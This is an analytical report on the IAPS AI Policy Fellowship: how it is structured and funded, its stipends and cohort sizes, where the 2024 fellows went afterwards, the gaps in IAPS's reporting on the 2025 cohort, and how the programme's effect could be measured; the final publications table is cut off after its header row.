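# The IAPS AI Policy Fellowship: design, cohorts and reported outcomes

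## How the fellowship works and how it has changed since 2024

The AI Policy Fellowship is a paid three-month programme run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, for people who want to work on AI policy. Each fellow takes on a project under a mentor, an AI policy expert at IAPS or a partner organisation. IAPS ran the first round in the summer of 2024 and the third in the summer of 2026. It plans to start a fourth in February 2027.

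*Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* announced that Rethink Priorities, an older research non-profit in California, had launched IAPS to reduce risks from frontier AI. IAPS names Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. The parent charity handles operations, and IAPS answers to its board. IAPS relies on philanthropic bodies and individual donors and takes no money from for-profit organisations.

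IAPS's best-documented funder is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025). In January 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,916,898 for salaries and running costs, "including researcher development", and that April it added $828,049 on the same terms (Open Philanthropy, 2024). Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) lists a further grant in April 2025 of $11,510,081 over two years for general support. The three grants total about $15.3 million, but none of the descriptions specifies an amount for the fellowship.

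Training people has been part of IAPS's mission since the think tank began. Its launch statement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, listed "talent pipelines" alongside research. IAPS now argues that dealing with frontier AI will be hard and will take strong policy talent, and that it is well suited to finding and training such people. The fellowship also has practical benefits for IAPS, because fellows help with their mentors' projects and IAPS counts itself among the employers of its alumni.

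A few terms recur in the fellows' work. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Compute is the processing power developers need to train and run those models, which in practice means specialised chips and the data centres that hold them. Compute governance means trying to steer AI by monitoring or limiting who has compute. Export controls are legal limits on what firms may sell or send abroad, and in this field the phrase usually refers to US limits on advanced chips. At its launch, IAPS had a team studying what those controls achieved and how the government might change them. *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, a more recent account of IAPS's work, also lists technical ways of enforcing the controls and "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which are features of the chips themselves that could, for example, confirm where a chip is.

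### From application to final presentation

IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* describes the coming round in more detail than IAPS has given for earlier ones. Those rounds had the same outline, with fellows spending two weeks together in Washington and then a longer period on projects.

Applicants start with a written application. The deadline for one of the two 2027 tracks was 27 September 2026, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. IAPS expected to reply by mid-October and to give applicants who passed this stage a written task and a short pre-recorded interview. A live interview was to follow in November, with final decisions by early December.

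IAPS looks mainly for good judgement and "a strong aptitude for understanding the implications of AI". Research and writing skills help but are not required, because some fellows do no research. Government experience, particularly in the US, counts in an applicant's favour. Applicants need no technical expertise or policy background, but they must show interest and fluency in the subjects IAPS works on, which IAPS calls a key part of selection. Fellows have therefore already shown some of what an employer in the field would look for, which makes it harder to credit the programme with the jobs they later get.

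In its 2024 call for the first round, IAPS said it would judge applications mainly on anonymised answers to set prompts. It asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the answers and not to send cover letters or photographs, and its hiring staff declined to meet applicants. The full call appears in Net Impact's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) AI Policy Fellowship*. IAPS does not mention anonymity in its outline of the 2027 selection stages.

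After selecting fellows, IAPS asks which projects and mentors they would prefer, then looks for a match among its own researchers and its wider network. The mentor makes the final decision. Fellows usually join work their mentor has already started, but each cohort includes a limited number of independent proposals from people with a strong idea and the skills to carry it out largely alone. The host organisation, meaning the body whose work the project belongs to, can be IAPS or a partner. Mentors for the 2026 cohort included staff of RAND, a large US policy research organisation, and of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance.

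All fellows then spend two weeks in Washington, from 22 February to 5 March in the 2027 round. They meet their mentors, receive training in AI systems and policy problems, and workshop their projects with one another. They also attend roundtables and policy briefings, and do a good deal of informal networking. IAPS contributes to travel and accommodation.

Fellows then spend ten weeks on a project, which might involve drafting a proposal, reviewing a bill, organising a meeting of officials or working on technical guidelines. They work independently but meet weekly with their mentor and with a manager at IAPS. A fellowship coordinator coaches them one-to-one each week on careers, project management and productivity, and they can bring drafts to weekly work-in-progress sessions. Fellows who choose Washington get a desk and daily lunch at the IAPS office. London fellows also get office space,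 though with fewer events, and the rest work remotely. Besides the stipend, fellows get access to healthcare benefits and $500 for professional development, and IAPS gives some of them extra money to help them change careers.

Fellows present their projects in the last week, but they can apply during the programme to stay longer. IAPS reports that more than half of its last cohort extended their stay, by between 4 and 12 weeks. If this means the 28 fellows of summer 2026, as the timing suggests, then at least 15 people stayed on, and some may have doubled their time. IAPS does not say whether fellows receive a stipend during extensions. Extensions also complicate any count of results, since work finished months after the official closing date may still belong to the fellowship.

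### Dates, size and money

The terms of the earlier rounds come from IAPS's calls for applications, many of which other sites copied. For 2025, Opportunities for Everyone's *AI Policy Fellowship 2025* has the fullest text, and NoticeBard has the same dates and stipends. For summer 2026, Rutgers lists the dates, Opportunities for Africans covers the two weeks in Washington, and On Think Tanks' *Summer 2026 IAPS AI Policy Fellowship* describes the range of people IAPS was seeking.

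| Cohort | Dates | Place | Size | Stipend | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 July to 11 October | Remote, with 8–19 July in Washington | 10 places advertised, 12 filled | $15,000 | All levels of experience; IAPS expected early- and mid-career professionals to be the strongest |
| 2025 | 1 September to 21 November | Washington or remote; everyone in Washington 1–12 September | 29 fellows | Fellows $15,000; Senior Fellows $22,000 | Anyone, with a policy or technical background welcome; two grades by seniority |
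| Summer 2026 | 1 June to 21 August | Washington or remote; everyone in Washington 1–12 June | 28 fellows, 10 of them senior | Fellows $15,000; Senior Fellows $22,000 | Past fellows ranged from undergraduates to people with decades of experience |
| Spring 2027 (planned) | 22 February to 14 May | Washington, London or remote; everyone in Washington 22 February to 5 March | Up to 45 places | Fellows $18,000; Senior Fellows $24,000; $3,000 more in Washington or London | Varied backgrounds; the Washington track requires the right to work in the US |

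The 2024 round lasted 14 weeks and later rounds lasted 12, although IAPS describes them all as three months long. The basic weekly stipend therefore rose faster than the headline figures, from about $1,070 in 2024 to $1,250 in 2025 and $1,500 in 2027.

Stipends for the 12 fellows in 2024, at $15,000 each, came to $180,000. The 2025 total depends on how many of the 29 fellows were Senior Fellows, whose stipend was $22,000 rather than $15,000. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026) counts five Senior Fellows and 24 Fellows, which gives a total of $470,000. The count comes from an automated check in which a language model compared IAPS's roster with the wiki's own entry. The same check could not confirm the entry's figure of more than 5,600 applicants. Each person counted in the wrong grade would change the stipend total by only $7,000.

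The same calculation for summer 2026, with ten Senior Fellows and 18 Fellows, gives $490,000. If IAPS fills all 45 places in 2027, stipends will cost at least $810,000 even if it appoints no Senior Fellows, not counting the supplements for Washington and London.

These totals assume that every fellow works full time for the standard term. They would be lower if some fellows worked part time, because IAPS pays those fellows pro rata, and higher if some received paid extensions. The full cost of the programme is higher because stipends don't cover travel, accommodation or the hours of mentors and coordinators. The 2025 stipends equal only about 8% of one year's share of the large Open Philanthropy grant, so stipends appear to be a modest part of what IAPS spends.

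### What changed after the first round

In 2024 the fellow's role was close to that of a research assistant. "Fellows will work on the supervisor's agenda," IAPS wrote in the call for applications that Net Impact published. IAPS expected fellows to help with research, condense policy ideas for government agencies and others, and co-author briefs, reports and op-eds. Their work had to fall within one of IAPS's focus areas at the time: compute governance, policy and standards, or international governance and China.

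By 2025 IAPS promised to set each project "in partnership with each fellow", according to a copy of its call on Opportunities for Everyone. A fellow might now finish an advanced draft, lead an event for officials, or write short pieces when a policy opportunity came up. The list of subjects had grown to include government procurement of AI and whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

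For 2027, IAPS has split the programme into two tracks. Research Track fellows settle on a question with their mentor in the first weeks, then lead the analysis and writing, and aim for something publishable. The Applied Track is for hands-on policy work that changes with events, such as running policy workshops, helping to assess grant applications and collaborating on memos. IAPS recommends it to people from government, operations, event organising or grantmaking, and to researchers who want to become practitioners.

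The change is real but smaller than the wording suggests. IAPS still places most fellows in a mentor's existing line of work, so they have gained more choice over the kind of work they do than over its subject. Practice in 2024 was also already looser than the call implied. In its account of the first cohort, IAPS credits one fellow with leading a public consultation and another with leading a partner's contribution to European rules. A fellow who spends ten weeks organising a closed workshop may fully meet the aims of the Applied Track without producing a public document, so judging the programme by its publication count will miss part of what fellows do.

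The range of fellows has also widened. IAPS predicted who would do best in the first round but opened it to people at every level of experience, not only early-career researchers. However, the single stipend of $15,000, which IAPS equated to $60,000 a year, offered little to someone well into a career. The senior grade, introduced in 2025, made such people easier to recruit.

IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, the roster for last summer, lists ten Senior Fellows and 18 other fellows. The Senior Fellows include Yvette Bourcicot, a former Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of the US Army, and Gabriela Ramos, who led work at UNESCO on an AI ethics instrument that 194 countries adopted. Seven of the ten have worked for the US or British government or armed forces, including a Marine Corps pilot and a British diplomat with ten years' service. The other 18 are mostly much younger. According to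 their biographies, ten of them were students, ranging from a second-year undergraduate at the University of North Carolina to doctoral candidates in philosophy. The most junior and most senior fellows may naturally return to a degree or an existing post after the fellowship, so getting a new job is a poor measure of success for the whole cohort.

The programme also covers policy outside the US. The 2024 call gave European standard-setting as an example of suitable work. Going by IAPS's project descriptions, at least six of that year's twelve fellows worked mainly on European or international questions, such as the EU's code of practice for AI developers or how one state could detect another's AI progress. The 2026 roster includes an Australian official who helped set up that country's AI Safety Institute, a researcher at a Brussels think tank and a local politician from Potsdam.

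Washington is still the centre of the fellowship, though. Every round has begun there, with attendance compulsory for nearly all fellows, and the 2027 programme offers more events there than in London. IAPS writes invitation letters to help foreign fellows get a visa for the opening fortnight, but it cannot sponsor US work visas, so fellows without the right to work in the US have to do the remaining ten weeks from outside the country.

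## The 2024 cohort: where the twelve fellows went

In early 2025, a few months after the fellowship ended, IAPS published an entry on each of the twelve fellows in its first cohort, giving their background, their project and what they did or planned to do immediately afterwards.

Some of the employers are little known outside the field. AI Futures Project, a small non-profit started by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts how AI will develop. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research non-profit with an office in London, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) is a US think tank that works on technology policy.

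| Fellow | Background | Project | Host organisation | Next step, as of early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamie Bernardi | Co-founder of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI | Early access to AI models for defence agencies, to help with cyber defence | Not named | Planned to look for a role in UK AI policy |
| Tao Burga | Recent graduate of Brown University | Governance mechanisms on chips; comparisons between AI and nuclear technology | Probably IAPS | Non-resident fellow at IFP; due to work at New York University |
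| Christian Chung | Doctoral student at Princeton; over ten years as a US government analyst | Secure federal purchasing of AI; detection methods for AI treaties | Not named | RAND fellowship alongside his doctorate |
| Christopher Covino | Contracted adviser at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Recommendations to US bodies on AI safety and security | Not named | Stayed at CISA; part-time advisory role at IAPS |
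| Romeo Dean | Final-year master's student in computer science at Harvard | Detection methods for AI treaties, with Chung | Not named | AI Futures Project, after finishing his degree |
| Rida Fayyaz | Technical project manager at firms including Tesla and Apple | Safeguards for AI agents | Not named | Senior Technical Program Manager in Responsible AI at Microsoft |
| Vinay Hiremath | Software engineer with machine-learning experience | A framework for auditing how people use AI | Probably IAPS | Accepted a post at GovAI in London |
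| Sumaya Nur Adan | AI risk adviser in the UK government | The international network of AI Safety Institutes | Not named | Continued as an Oxford research affiliate and on a project with IAPS |
| Amin Oueslati | Former McKinsey consultant on digital government | The EU code of practice for AI developers | The Future Society | Associate at The Future Society, Berlin |
| Ulysse Richard | Consultant at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs; master's student | Confidence-building measures between states | Not named | Stayed at the UN office; finishing his degree |
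| Jonathan Schmidt | Master's in cognitive sciences; research at a digital rights group | The EU code of practice, mainly duties to monitor models already on the market | The Future Society | Analyst at The Future Society, Brussels |
| Tereza Zoumpalova | Master's in international economic policy; internships at the European Parliament and OECD | Public consultation before the Paris AI Action Summit | The Future Society | Associate at The Future Society, Paris |

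IAPS names a host for only three fellows, all at The Future Society. IAPS biographies from the start of the fellowship suggest that it hosted at least two others itself. *Vinay Hiremath* describes Hiremath as a fellow working on policy and standards at IAPS, and *Tao Burga* uses similar wording for Burga's work on compute governance.

The same biographies show that many of the fellows already had experience in AI safety or governance. Hiremath had taught on courses for AI safety engineers, and Burga had helped lead a student AI safety group at Brown. Bernardi had just finished a fellowship at GovAI, according to IAPS's *Jamie Bernardi*. Dean had spent six months forecasting the AI chip industry at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, according to IAPS's *Romeo Dean*, and he later forecast chip production at AI Futures Project. Fayyaz, who came from engineering, looks more like a career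 changer. Some of the others might well have found similar work without IAPS.

Projects could narrow considerably over the three months. Bernardi planned to study how governments might help society adapt to advanced AI, and what Britain and the US could learn from each other. He finished with a proposal for agreements between AI developers and defence agencies. Covino instead produced several smaller pieces, including recommendations on a bill and an article on what AI firms could learn from self-regulation in the electricity industry.

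### How many found jobs

IAPS gives no success rate for the cohort, so any figure depends on how the reader classifies the entries. Six fellows had started or accepted staff jobs. Oueslati, Schmidt and Zoumpalova had joined The Future Society, and Fayyaz had started at Microsoft. Hiremath had accepted a post at GovAI, and Dean was due to join AI Futures Project when he graduated.

Chung and Burga had new fellowships or part-time posts. Covino, Nur Adan and Richard were mainly continuing their existing work, and Bernardi was still looking for a position.

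| What counts as success | Fellows | Share of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| A new staff job somewhere other than the named host | 3 | 25% |
| A new staff job already started | 4 | 33% |
| A new staff job started or accepted | 6 | 50% |
| A placement: a new job or fellowship started or accepted | 8 | 67% |
| Any new role, including Covino's part-time one | 9 | 75% |
| Any AI-related work or study to go to, new or old | 11 | 92% |

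A fair summary could therefore put this cohort's success rate anywhere from a quarter to more than nine-tenths. Each of the twelve fellows changes the rate by about eight percentage points, and some are hard to classify. *Tao Burga*, a profile from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives Burga's post at New York University as junior research scientist. Many people would call that a staff job, which would raise the count from six to seven.

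Going by IAPS's entries, five of the twelve had a degree to finish or an existing post to return to: Chung, Covino, Dean, Nur Adan and Richard. Of the other seven, five had staff jobs and Burga had a mixture of posts, so only Bernardi had no work arranged. Six out of seven is probably the fairest measure of how many fellows who needed work found it, though seven people are too few to predict how later cohorts will do.

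IAPS deserves credit for listing all twelve fellows, including the three whose working lives had changed little and the one without a job, rather than advertising only the six staff jobs. Its current recruitment material is less informative. It lists seven organisations where alumni have taken full-time roles, but doesn't give the number who went to each or the number who found no such role. Four of the seven (AI Futures Project, RAND, IFP and The Future Society) took people from the 2024 cohort, but the RAND case was Chung's fellowship, which he held while studying for his doctorate.

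### Hiring by The Future Society

Three of the six fellows who got staff jobs joined The Future Society, which had hosted their projects. IAPS reports no other fellows placed there. Only three of the other nine fellows got staff jobs.

This may show that the fellowship works as a trial period. The host sees a fellow do the real work for three months before deciding whether to hire them, which is a better test than an interview. The jobs at The Future Society built closely on the fellows' projects. Oueslati had led the organization's contribution to two working groups on the EU code, one on identifying and assessing risks and the other on reducing them, and would now represent it in both. Schmidt also continued working on the code and added research on how to decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Zoumpalova continued working on the Paris summit.

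At least two of the three hires also stayed on. Oueslati had been promoted from Associate to Senior Associate by June 2026, according to *Amin Oueslati*, a profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where he is also an affiliate. The Future Society's profile *Tereza Zoumpalova* still listed her as an Associate in August 2026, when the summit was long over and she had moved to international AI governance more broadly.

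These three jobs are weak evidence of how other employers would have judged the same fellows in an open competition. All three came from The Future Society at a busy time, when the EU was drafting its code and France was preparing its summit. The organization was working on both, and the fellows already knew the material.

Oueslati's link with The Future Society may also have predated the fellowship, which began in July. According to re:publica's *Amin Oueslati*, a speaker biography for a German conference in May 2024, he would spend the next couple of months with the organisation in Brussels, working on EU rules for general-purpose AI. This may refer to the IAPS placement, if he had already arranged it, or to a separate, earlier stay. If it was a separate stay, IAPS did less to connect him with The Future Society than its report implies.

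IAPS's own hiring suggests a limit to the trial-period idea. It appears to have hosted several of the fellows, but it did not report hiring any of the twelve as regular staff. Covino got his part-time advisory role, and Nur Adan kept working with IAPS on a platform that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had commissioned for governments to share knowledge about AI safety. A successful trial leads to a job only if the host has a vacancy and the money to fill it. The Future Society evidently had both that winter, but this gives future fellows little reason to expect the same from another host.

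### Europe and Washington

The cohort's many projects on policy outside the US covered more than EU rules and the French summit. Nur Adan studied cooperation between national AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Richard looked at measures that states could realistically agree on to make AI development more predictable. Dean and Chung's work on detection matters for any treaty, because a state is unlikely to accept limits if it can't tell whether its rivals are keeping to them.

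Most of the jobs were outside the US too. Four of the six staff posts were in Berlin, Brussels, Paris and London, and Bernardi was looking for work in Britain.

IAPS did not report any fellow newly joining the US government. Covino, the only fellow whose next step was in a federal agency, had worked at CISA as a contracted adviser before the fellowship and continued there. Chung had already left government for academia after more than a decade as an analyst, though he remained an officer in the Navy Reserve. IAPS's current claim that alumni have gone on to full-time government roles therefore needs support from later cohorts, unless it includes people who already worked in government.

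Fellows can still work on US policy from outside government. Covino drafted recommendations for an AI advisory board at the Department of Homeland Security and for guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Burga has probably done the most of this work since the fellowship. IFP's page *Tao Burga* lists seven reports from March 2025 to January 2026, including advice for the White House's AI Action Plan and three papers on whether and on what terms US firms should be able to sell advanced chips to China.

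### What happened after early 2025

Later biographies, mostly on the websites of employers and research groups, extend the record beyond IAPS's report for eight of the twelve fellows. The exceptions are Covino, Fayyaz, Richard and Schmidt. People who stay in AI policy are more likely to have such biographies than people who leave it, so the eight may make the whole cohort's outcomes look better than they were.

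IAPS had listed at least one upcoming post for four of them, and all four took up those posts. Chung was a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND in 2025, according to CNAS's *Christian Chung*. Burga was at New York University in October 2025, as planned, according to his CNAS profile. GovAI's *Vinay Hiremath* listed him as a Research Scholar in November 2025. AI Futures Project's staff list included Dean as a researcher on 4 December 2026, nearly two years after IAPS announced the plan. This is modest but useful evidence that IAPS did not report jobs that never happened.

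Dean is one of two former IAPS fellows among the seven people on that staff list. The other, Brendan Halstead, forecasts AI capabilities. By May 2026 Dean was also a mentor at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Not every job lasted. GovAI's *Team* no longer listed Hiremath among its staff on 26 November 2026, a year after his biography had placed him there. He may have moved to another post in the field or left it. Chung's RAND fellowship had also ended by June 2026, when the *Christian Chung* page of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, listed it among his past roles. He was then still working on his Princeton doctorate and was a visiting fellow at the think tank, a post he had held since at least 2025.

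In October 2025, Burga was still a non-resident fellow at IFP alongside his university job. IFP's later profile, whose newest listed report dates from January 2026, lists him as a Technology Fellow and describes his New York University job as a past one. Anyone counting staff jobs in early 2025 could reasonably have left him out, but a count a year later would probably include him.

Nur Adan's career changed even more. IAPS's early-2025 entry listed her as continuing existing work, which most definitions of success in the table above don't count. By December 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sumaya Nur Adan* described her UK government role as past, while she remained a research affiliate at Oxford. In November 2026, IAPS reported that she had co-founded the Center for AI Security and Access and was pursuing a doctorate in computer science at Oxford. Both came well after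 the fellowship, which shows how much a report written a few months after a fellowship can miss. IAPS does not explain how far her project on AI Safety Institutes led to either.

Bernardi, the one fellow without a next job in early 2025, kept working in the field. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, described him in a 2025 biography as an independent AI policy researcher. He had planned to look for a settled role in UK policy. He had written for the institute about AI companions and their possible long-term effects on people, which is close to the subject he brought to IAPS, how society can adapt to AI.

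## The 2025 cohort: what IAPS reports and what is missing

The second cohort was more than twice the size of the first, but IAPS has published much less about what its members did next. In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) reported choosing 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants, an acceptance rate of about 0.5%.

The acceptance rate probably overstates the competition. A first application may not have taken long, since IAPS had suggested a two-hour limit in 2024. Websites that list opportunities of every kind also publicised the programme well beyond AI policy. One such notice, andpurpose.world's *IAPS AI Policy Fellowship 2025*, listed the stipend as a "grant amount" of up to $22,000. IAPS does not say how many of the 5,600 applicants got past the first stage, which would be a better measure of the competition. But even if only one applicant in ten had a realistic chance, IAPS accepted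 about 5% of that group, which is still selective.

### Who the fellows were

IAPS's 2025 roster lists the fellows and their work. Senior Fellows made up about a sixth of the cohort, based on Longterm Wiki's automated count of five, compared with more than a third in 2026.

Chips were a prominent subject. One fellow, Akula, worked on export controls and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that advanced AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data. Another, Avellar, worked with RAND on ways to verify whether buyers comply with chip export controls. Rafael Andersson Lipcsey worked on a distributed AI strategy for Europe, continuing the first cohort's interest in European policy.

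By February 2025, months before the fellowship began, Andersson Lipcsey was already a research assistant on AI governance at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI's page *Rafael Andersson Lipcsey* describes a background in economics and political science, work in finance, diplomacy and economic modelling, and several earlier research projects on AI governance.

Before the fellowship, Dave Banerjee studied computer science at Columbia University, focusing on cryptography and reverse engineering, and worked as a security engineer, according to MATS's *Dave Banerjee*. His fellowship report was about protecting AI systems from tampering.

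### What happened to them

Banerjee is the only member of the 2025 cohort whose next job IAPS lists on its current programme page. He is now a researcher at IAPS, on its compute policy team. MATS also lists him at IAPS.

Brendan Halstead, one of the two former IAPS fellows on the staff of AI Futures Project, must also have been in the 2025 cohort, since he was in neither the 2024 nor the 2026 cohort. He may have joined AI Futures Project after the fellowship or already had a connection with it.

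Two of the 29 fellows (7%) therefore have a known post. The other 27 may have done just as well, so this is not a placement rate. For the 2024 cohort, IAPS accounted for all twelve fellows within a few months, and eight had a new job or fellowship. IAPS appears to have published no such report for 2025, although more than a year has passed since the programme closed on 21 November 2025. Its review of 2025 came out too soon after that date to include much about careers.

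The rosters have also become less informative. The 2025 roster at least covers the fellows' work, but IAPS gives only biographies for 2026. This is partly excusable, because the 2026 fellowship ended in August and many fellows stayed on into the autumn. Still, readers can learn more about what happened to the 12 fellows of 2024 than about the 57 who followed them.

### The list of alumni employers

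Instead of a cohort report, IAPS gives applicants a list of organisations that alumni have joined. In January 2026, according to the notice on Opportunities for Youth, alumni had gone on to work in government, industry and think tanks "including RAND, Institute for Progress, Center for Health Security, and IAPS". By late November, IAPS had added AI Futures Project, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society to the list, and was describing the positions alumni had taken at all of these organisations as "full-time roles".

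The new names may reflect earlier hires. The Future Society had taken on three fellows by early 2025, but the January notice a year later did not list it. IAPS's call may also have already included the words "full-time", since Opportunities for Youth was paraphrasing it and could have dropped them.

The list gives no names or cohorts, but most of the organisations match fellows whose careers are public.

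| Organisation | Known or possible match | Does "full-time role" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Romeo Dean (2024); Brendan Halstead (2025) | Probably; both are on the staff list |
| The Future Society | Amin Oueslati, Jonathan Schmidt and Tereza Zoumpalova (all 2024) | Yes, as far as their job titles show |
| IAPS | Christopher Covino (2024); Dave Banerjee (2025) | Probably; both are staff researchers |
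| Institute for Progress | Tao Burga (2024) | Not at first, when he was a non-resident fellow; possibly now |
| RAND | Christian Chung (2024) | Doubtful; he held a fellowship alongside a doctorate |
| Center for Health Security | Possibly Allison Berke | Doubtful |
| Future of Life Institute | None known | Unknown |

The list includes a change in Covino's position that happened after the 2024 report. At the time of that report, he was only advising IAPS part time. He has since become a Senior Researcher there, according to IAPS's *Christopher Covino*. IAPS thus eventually hired one of its first fellows, after a trial longer than the fellowship itself.

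The Center for Health Security, a research centre at Johns Hopkins University, is harder to match to a fellow. The centre's page *Allison Berke* describes Berke, a bioengineer who works on biosecurity and AI, as a Contributing Scholar "through" IAPS and a senior engineer at RAND. She may have been an IAPS fellow or had some other tie to IAPS. If she was a fellow, it must have been in 2025, and she could account for both RAND and the Center for Health Security on the list. Because she also works at RAND, she is unlikely to be working full time at the centre.

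"Full-time roles" fairly describes the connection with three of the seven organisations and perhaps a fourth, but not the known connection with RAND. Only IAPS can supply the evidence for the other two, and a name and a year beside each organisation would be enough.

IAPS also mentions full-time roles in industry and government. Rida Fayyaz's job at Microsoft is an example from industry. As with the first cohort, no 2025 fellow is publicly known to have taken a new government job, but some of the 27 whose careers are unaccounted for may well have.

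Lists like this also come to sound more certain as other people copy them. By March 2026, Longterm Wiki's entry listed alumni as "placed at" RAND, the Institute for Progress and the Center for Health Security. The wiki's automated check then found no placement information on the 2025 roster, the only source it consulted.

### What similar programmes publish

Like IAPS, GovAI advertises its successes. It runs a similar three-month fellowship and had a record 74 participants in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The director's introduction lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute as destinations for alumni that year. These examples cover all of GovAI's programmes, not just the fellowship, and the introduction gives no names or numbers for them. Elsewhere, GovAI names three former Research Scholars to whom it gave more permanent posts.

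ERA, a Cambridge-based fellowship on AI risk, goes further in naming alumni. Its *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of the more than 200 fellows ERA has supported, with their employers. Readers can check these entries, and at least one is out of date. The list places Claire Dennis at GovAI, but ERA's own profile of her higher up places her at Microsoft. ERA chose the 27 because they work on risks from frontier AI, so their share of all fellows does not show how the typical fellow fared.

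GovAI and ERA also publish what each cohort worked on. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes the fellows' projects, and ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* gives a project title for each person. IAPS's 2025 roster is comparable. For reporting career outcomes, however, the best model for IAPS is its own 2024 report, which included the fellows who had no new job to announce.

### Would they have done well anyway?

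Even a complete report on the 29 fellows would not show how much the fellowship had helped them, because nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, which is what they would have done without it. IAPS selects for qualities that employers also want, so some of the 29 would have found good jobs anyway. This selection effect means that their success partly reflects whom IAPS picked. The more carefully a programme selects, the less its alumni's success reveals about how much it helped them.

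Some invented figures show how large the error could be. Suppose that a year later 70% of the fellows work in AI policy, compared with 10% of all applicants. The fellowship would appear to have an effect of 60 percentage points. Suppose that IAPS also follows up the people it interviewed in the last round but turned down, and finds that 55% of them work in AI policy. The effect would then appear to be closer to 15 points, and even that may be too high, because IAPS presumably had reasons for preferring the people it chose.

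Banerjee, for example, had taken part in GovAI's summer fellowship and two technical AI safety training programmes, ARENA and SPAR, as well as the IAPS fellowship, before he joined the IAPS staff, according to IAPS. Each of the four programmes could reasonably count him as a success, so adding up their successes would count him four times. His record also suggests that he was already set on this field. The IAPS fellowship may still have mattered a great deal to him, since it introduced him to the team that hired him, but it most likely affected which job he got and how soon he got it.

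This overlap between programmes is common. At least five of the 28 fellows in the 2026 cohort had already held fellowships or research places at other AI safety or policy programmes, including MATS, GovAI and the Institute for Law and AI. ERA's alumni list includes Oscar Delaney, who works at IAPS.

The fellowship may still achieve a good deal. Able people can be slow to find their way into a small field, and a stipend and an introduction may help an engineer who has never met a policy researcher more than they help someone already at a think tank. One ERA fellow from 2023 thought it "highly likely" that they would not have had their current position without that programme. Such testimony deserves some weight because fellows know what other offers they had. But ERA chose the 12 testimonials it published, and people are not very good at judging how their lives would otherwise have gone.

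Fellows' job placements can also overstate the fellowship's benefit to the field as a whole. If a think tank has one vacancy and hires a fellow, another candidate misses out. The fellowship then adds only the difference between what the two would contribute in that job, unless the think tank would otherwise have left it empty.

### What better evidence would take

The most useful comparison would be with rejected finalists, who in the 2027 round would be the people who reach the live interview but do not get an offer. With thousands of applicants for a few dozen places, IAPS should have many strong candidates who narrowly miss out. Many of them will have gone to GovAI, ERA or a similar programme instead, but the comparison should reflect that, because the realistic alternative to IAPS for people this strong is often another fellowship.

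The cohort is too small to give a precise estimate. In the invented example, with 29 fellows and 29 finalists, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way (a 95% confidence interval), so the true effect could be anything from a small harm to a very large benefit. Following up 100 finalists instead of 29 would only reduce the margin to about 19 points, because there would still be just 29 fellows. Pooling all the rounds would help more. If IAPS fills its 45 places in 2027, it will have had 114 fellows, and with as many finalists the margin would fall to about 12 points. That assumes IAPS kept the records and that the programme has stayed similar enough for the rounds to be combined, which is debatable given how much it has changed since 2024.

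Choosing at random among equally good finalists would remove the doubt about IAPS's preferences. But it would be awkward, because mentors have the final say on whom they work with and a project may need a particular skill. Rejected finalists also have little reason to answer a survey from an organisation that turned them down. IAPS could look up their public profiles instead, though people who have left the field would be harder to find.

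Surveying all alumni at fixed intervals is much easier. IAPS could ask every fellow after six months, one year and two years what they do, whether the job is new, whether it is full time and what they would probably have done without the fellowship. It could also ask the last question on the fellowship's first day, before success or disappointment affects the answer. Fixed dates matter because careers in this field change quickly, as several 2024 fellows' careers did within a year or two.

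Such a survey would not measure the fellowship's effect, and with a cohort this small, missing replies could badly skew the result. If 20 of the 29 fellows replied and 15 of those had jobs in AI policy, IAPS could report a rate of 75%. The true rate could be anywhere from 52% to 83%, depending on the nine who did not reply, so IAPS would need to publish the number of replies with the result. It could also fill some of the gaps itself, since it coached every fellow weekly for three months and presumably knows where most of them went. Some fellows, particularly those in security jobs, may not want to be named in a public report, but IAPS could still count them in the totals.

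## What the fellows published

The 2024 and 2025 rounds produced at least four publications, and probably a fifth. Readers can judge the quality of this work directly, whereas fellows' careers depend on much besides the fellowship.

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) has the clearest link to the fellowship, because it includes a note that Tao Burga did his part of the work as an IAPS fellow. On its programme page, IAPS describes two more publications as fellows' work. Sumaya Nur Adan wrote the commentary *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) with Guest and Araujo, and Dave Banerjee wrote the report *AI Integrity* (2026) with Aarne. Christopher Covino wrote *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, and signed it as an IAPS fellow.

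*AI Agent Governance*, an April 2025 IAPS guide, may have come out of Rida Fayyaz's fellowship. Longterm Wiki lists Fayyaz as a co-author, and the guide covers ways of making AI agents safer, which was also the subject of Fayyaz's project, a taxonomy of safeguards for agents. IAPS does not tie the guide to the fellowship.

| Fellow (cohort) | Title | Co-authors | Date | Publisher | Link to the fellowship project |
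|---|---|---|---|---|---|
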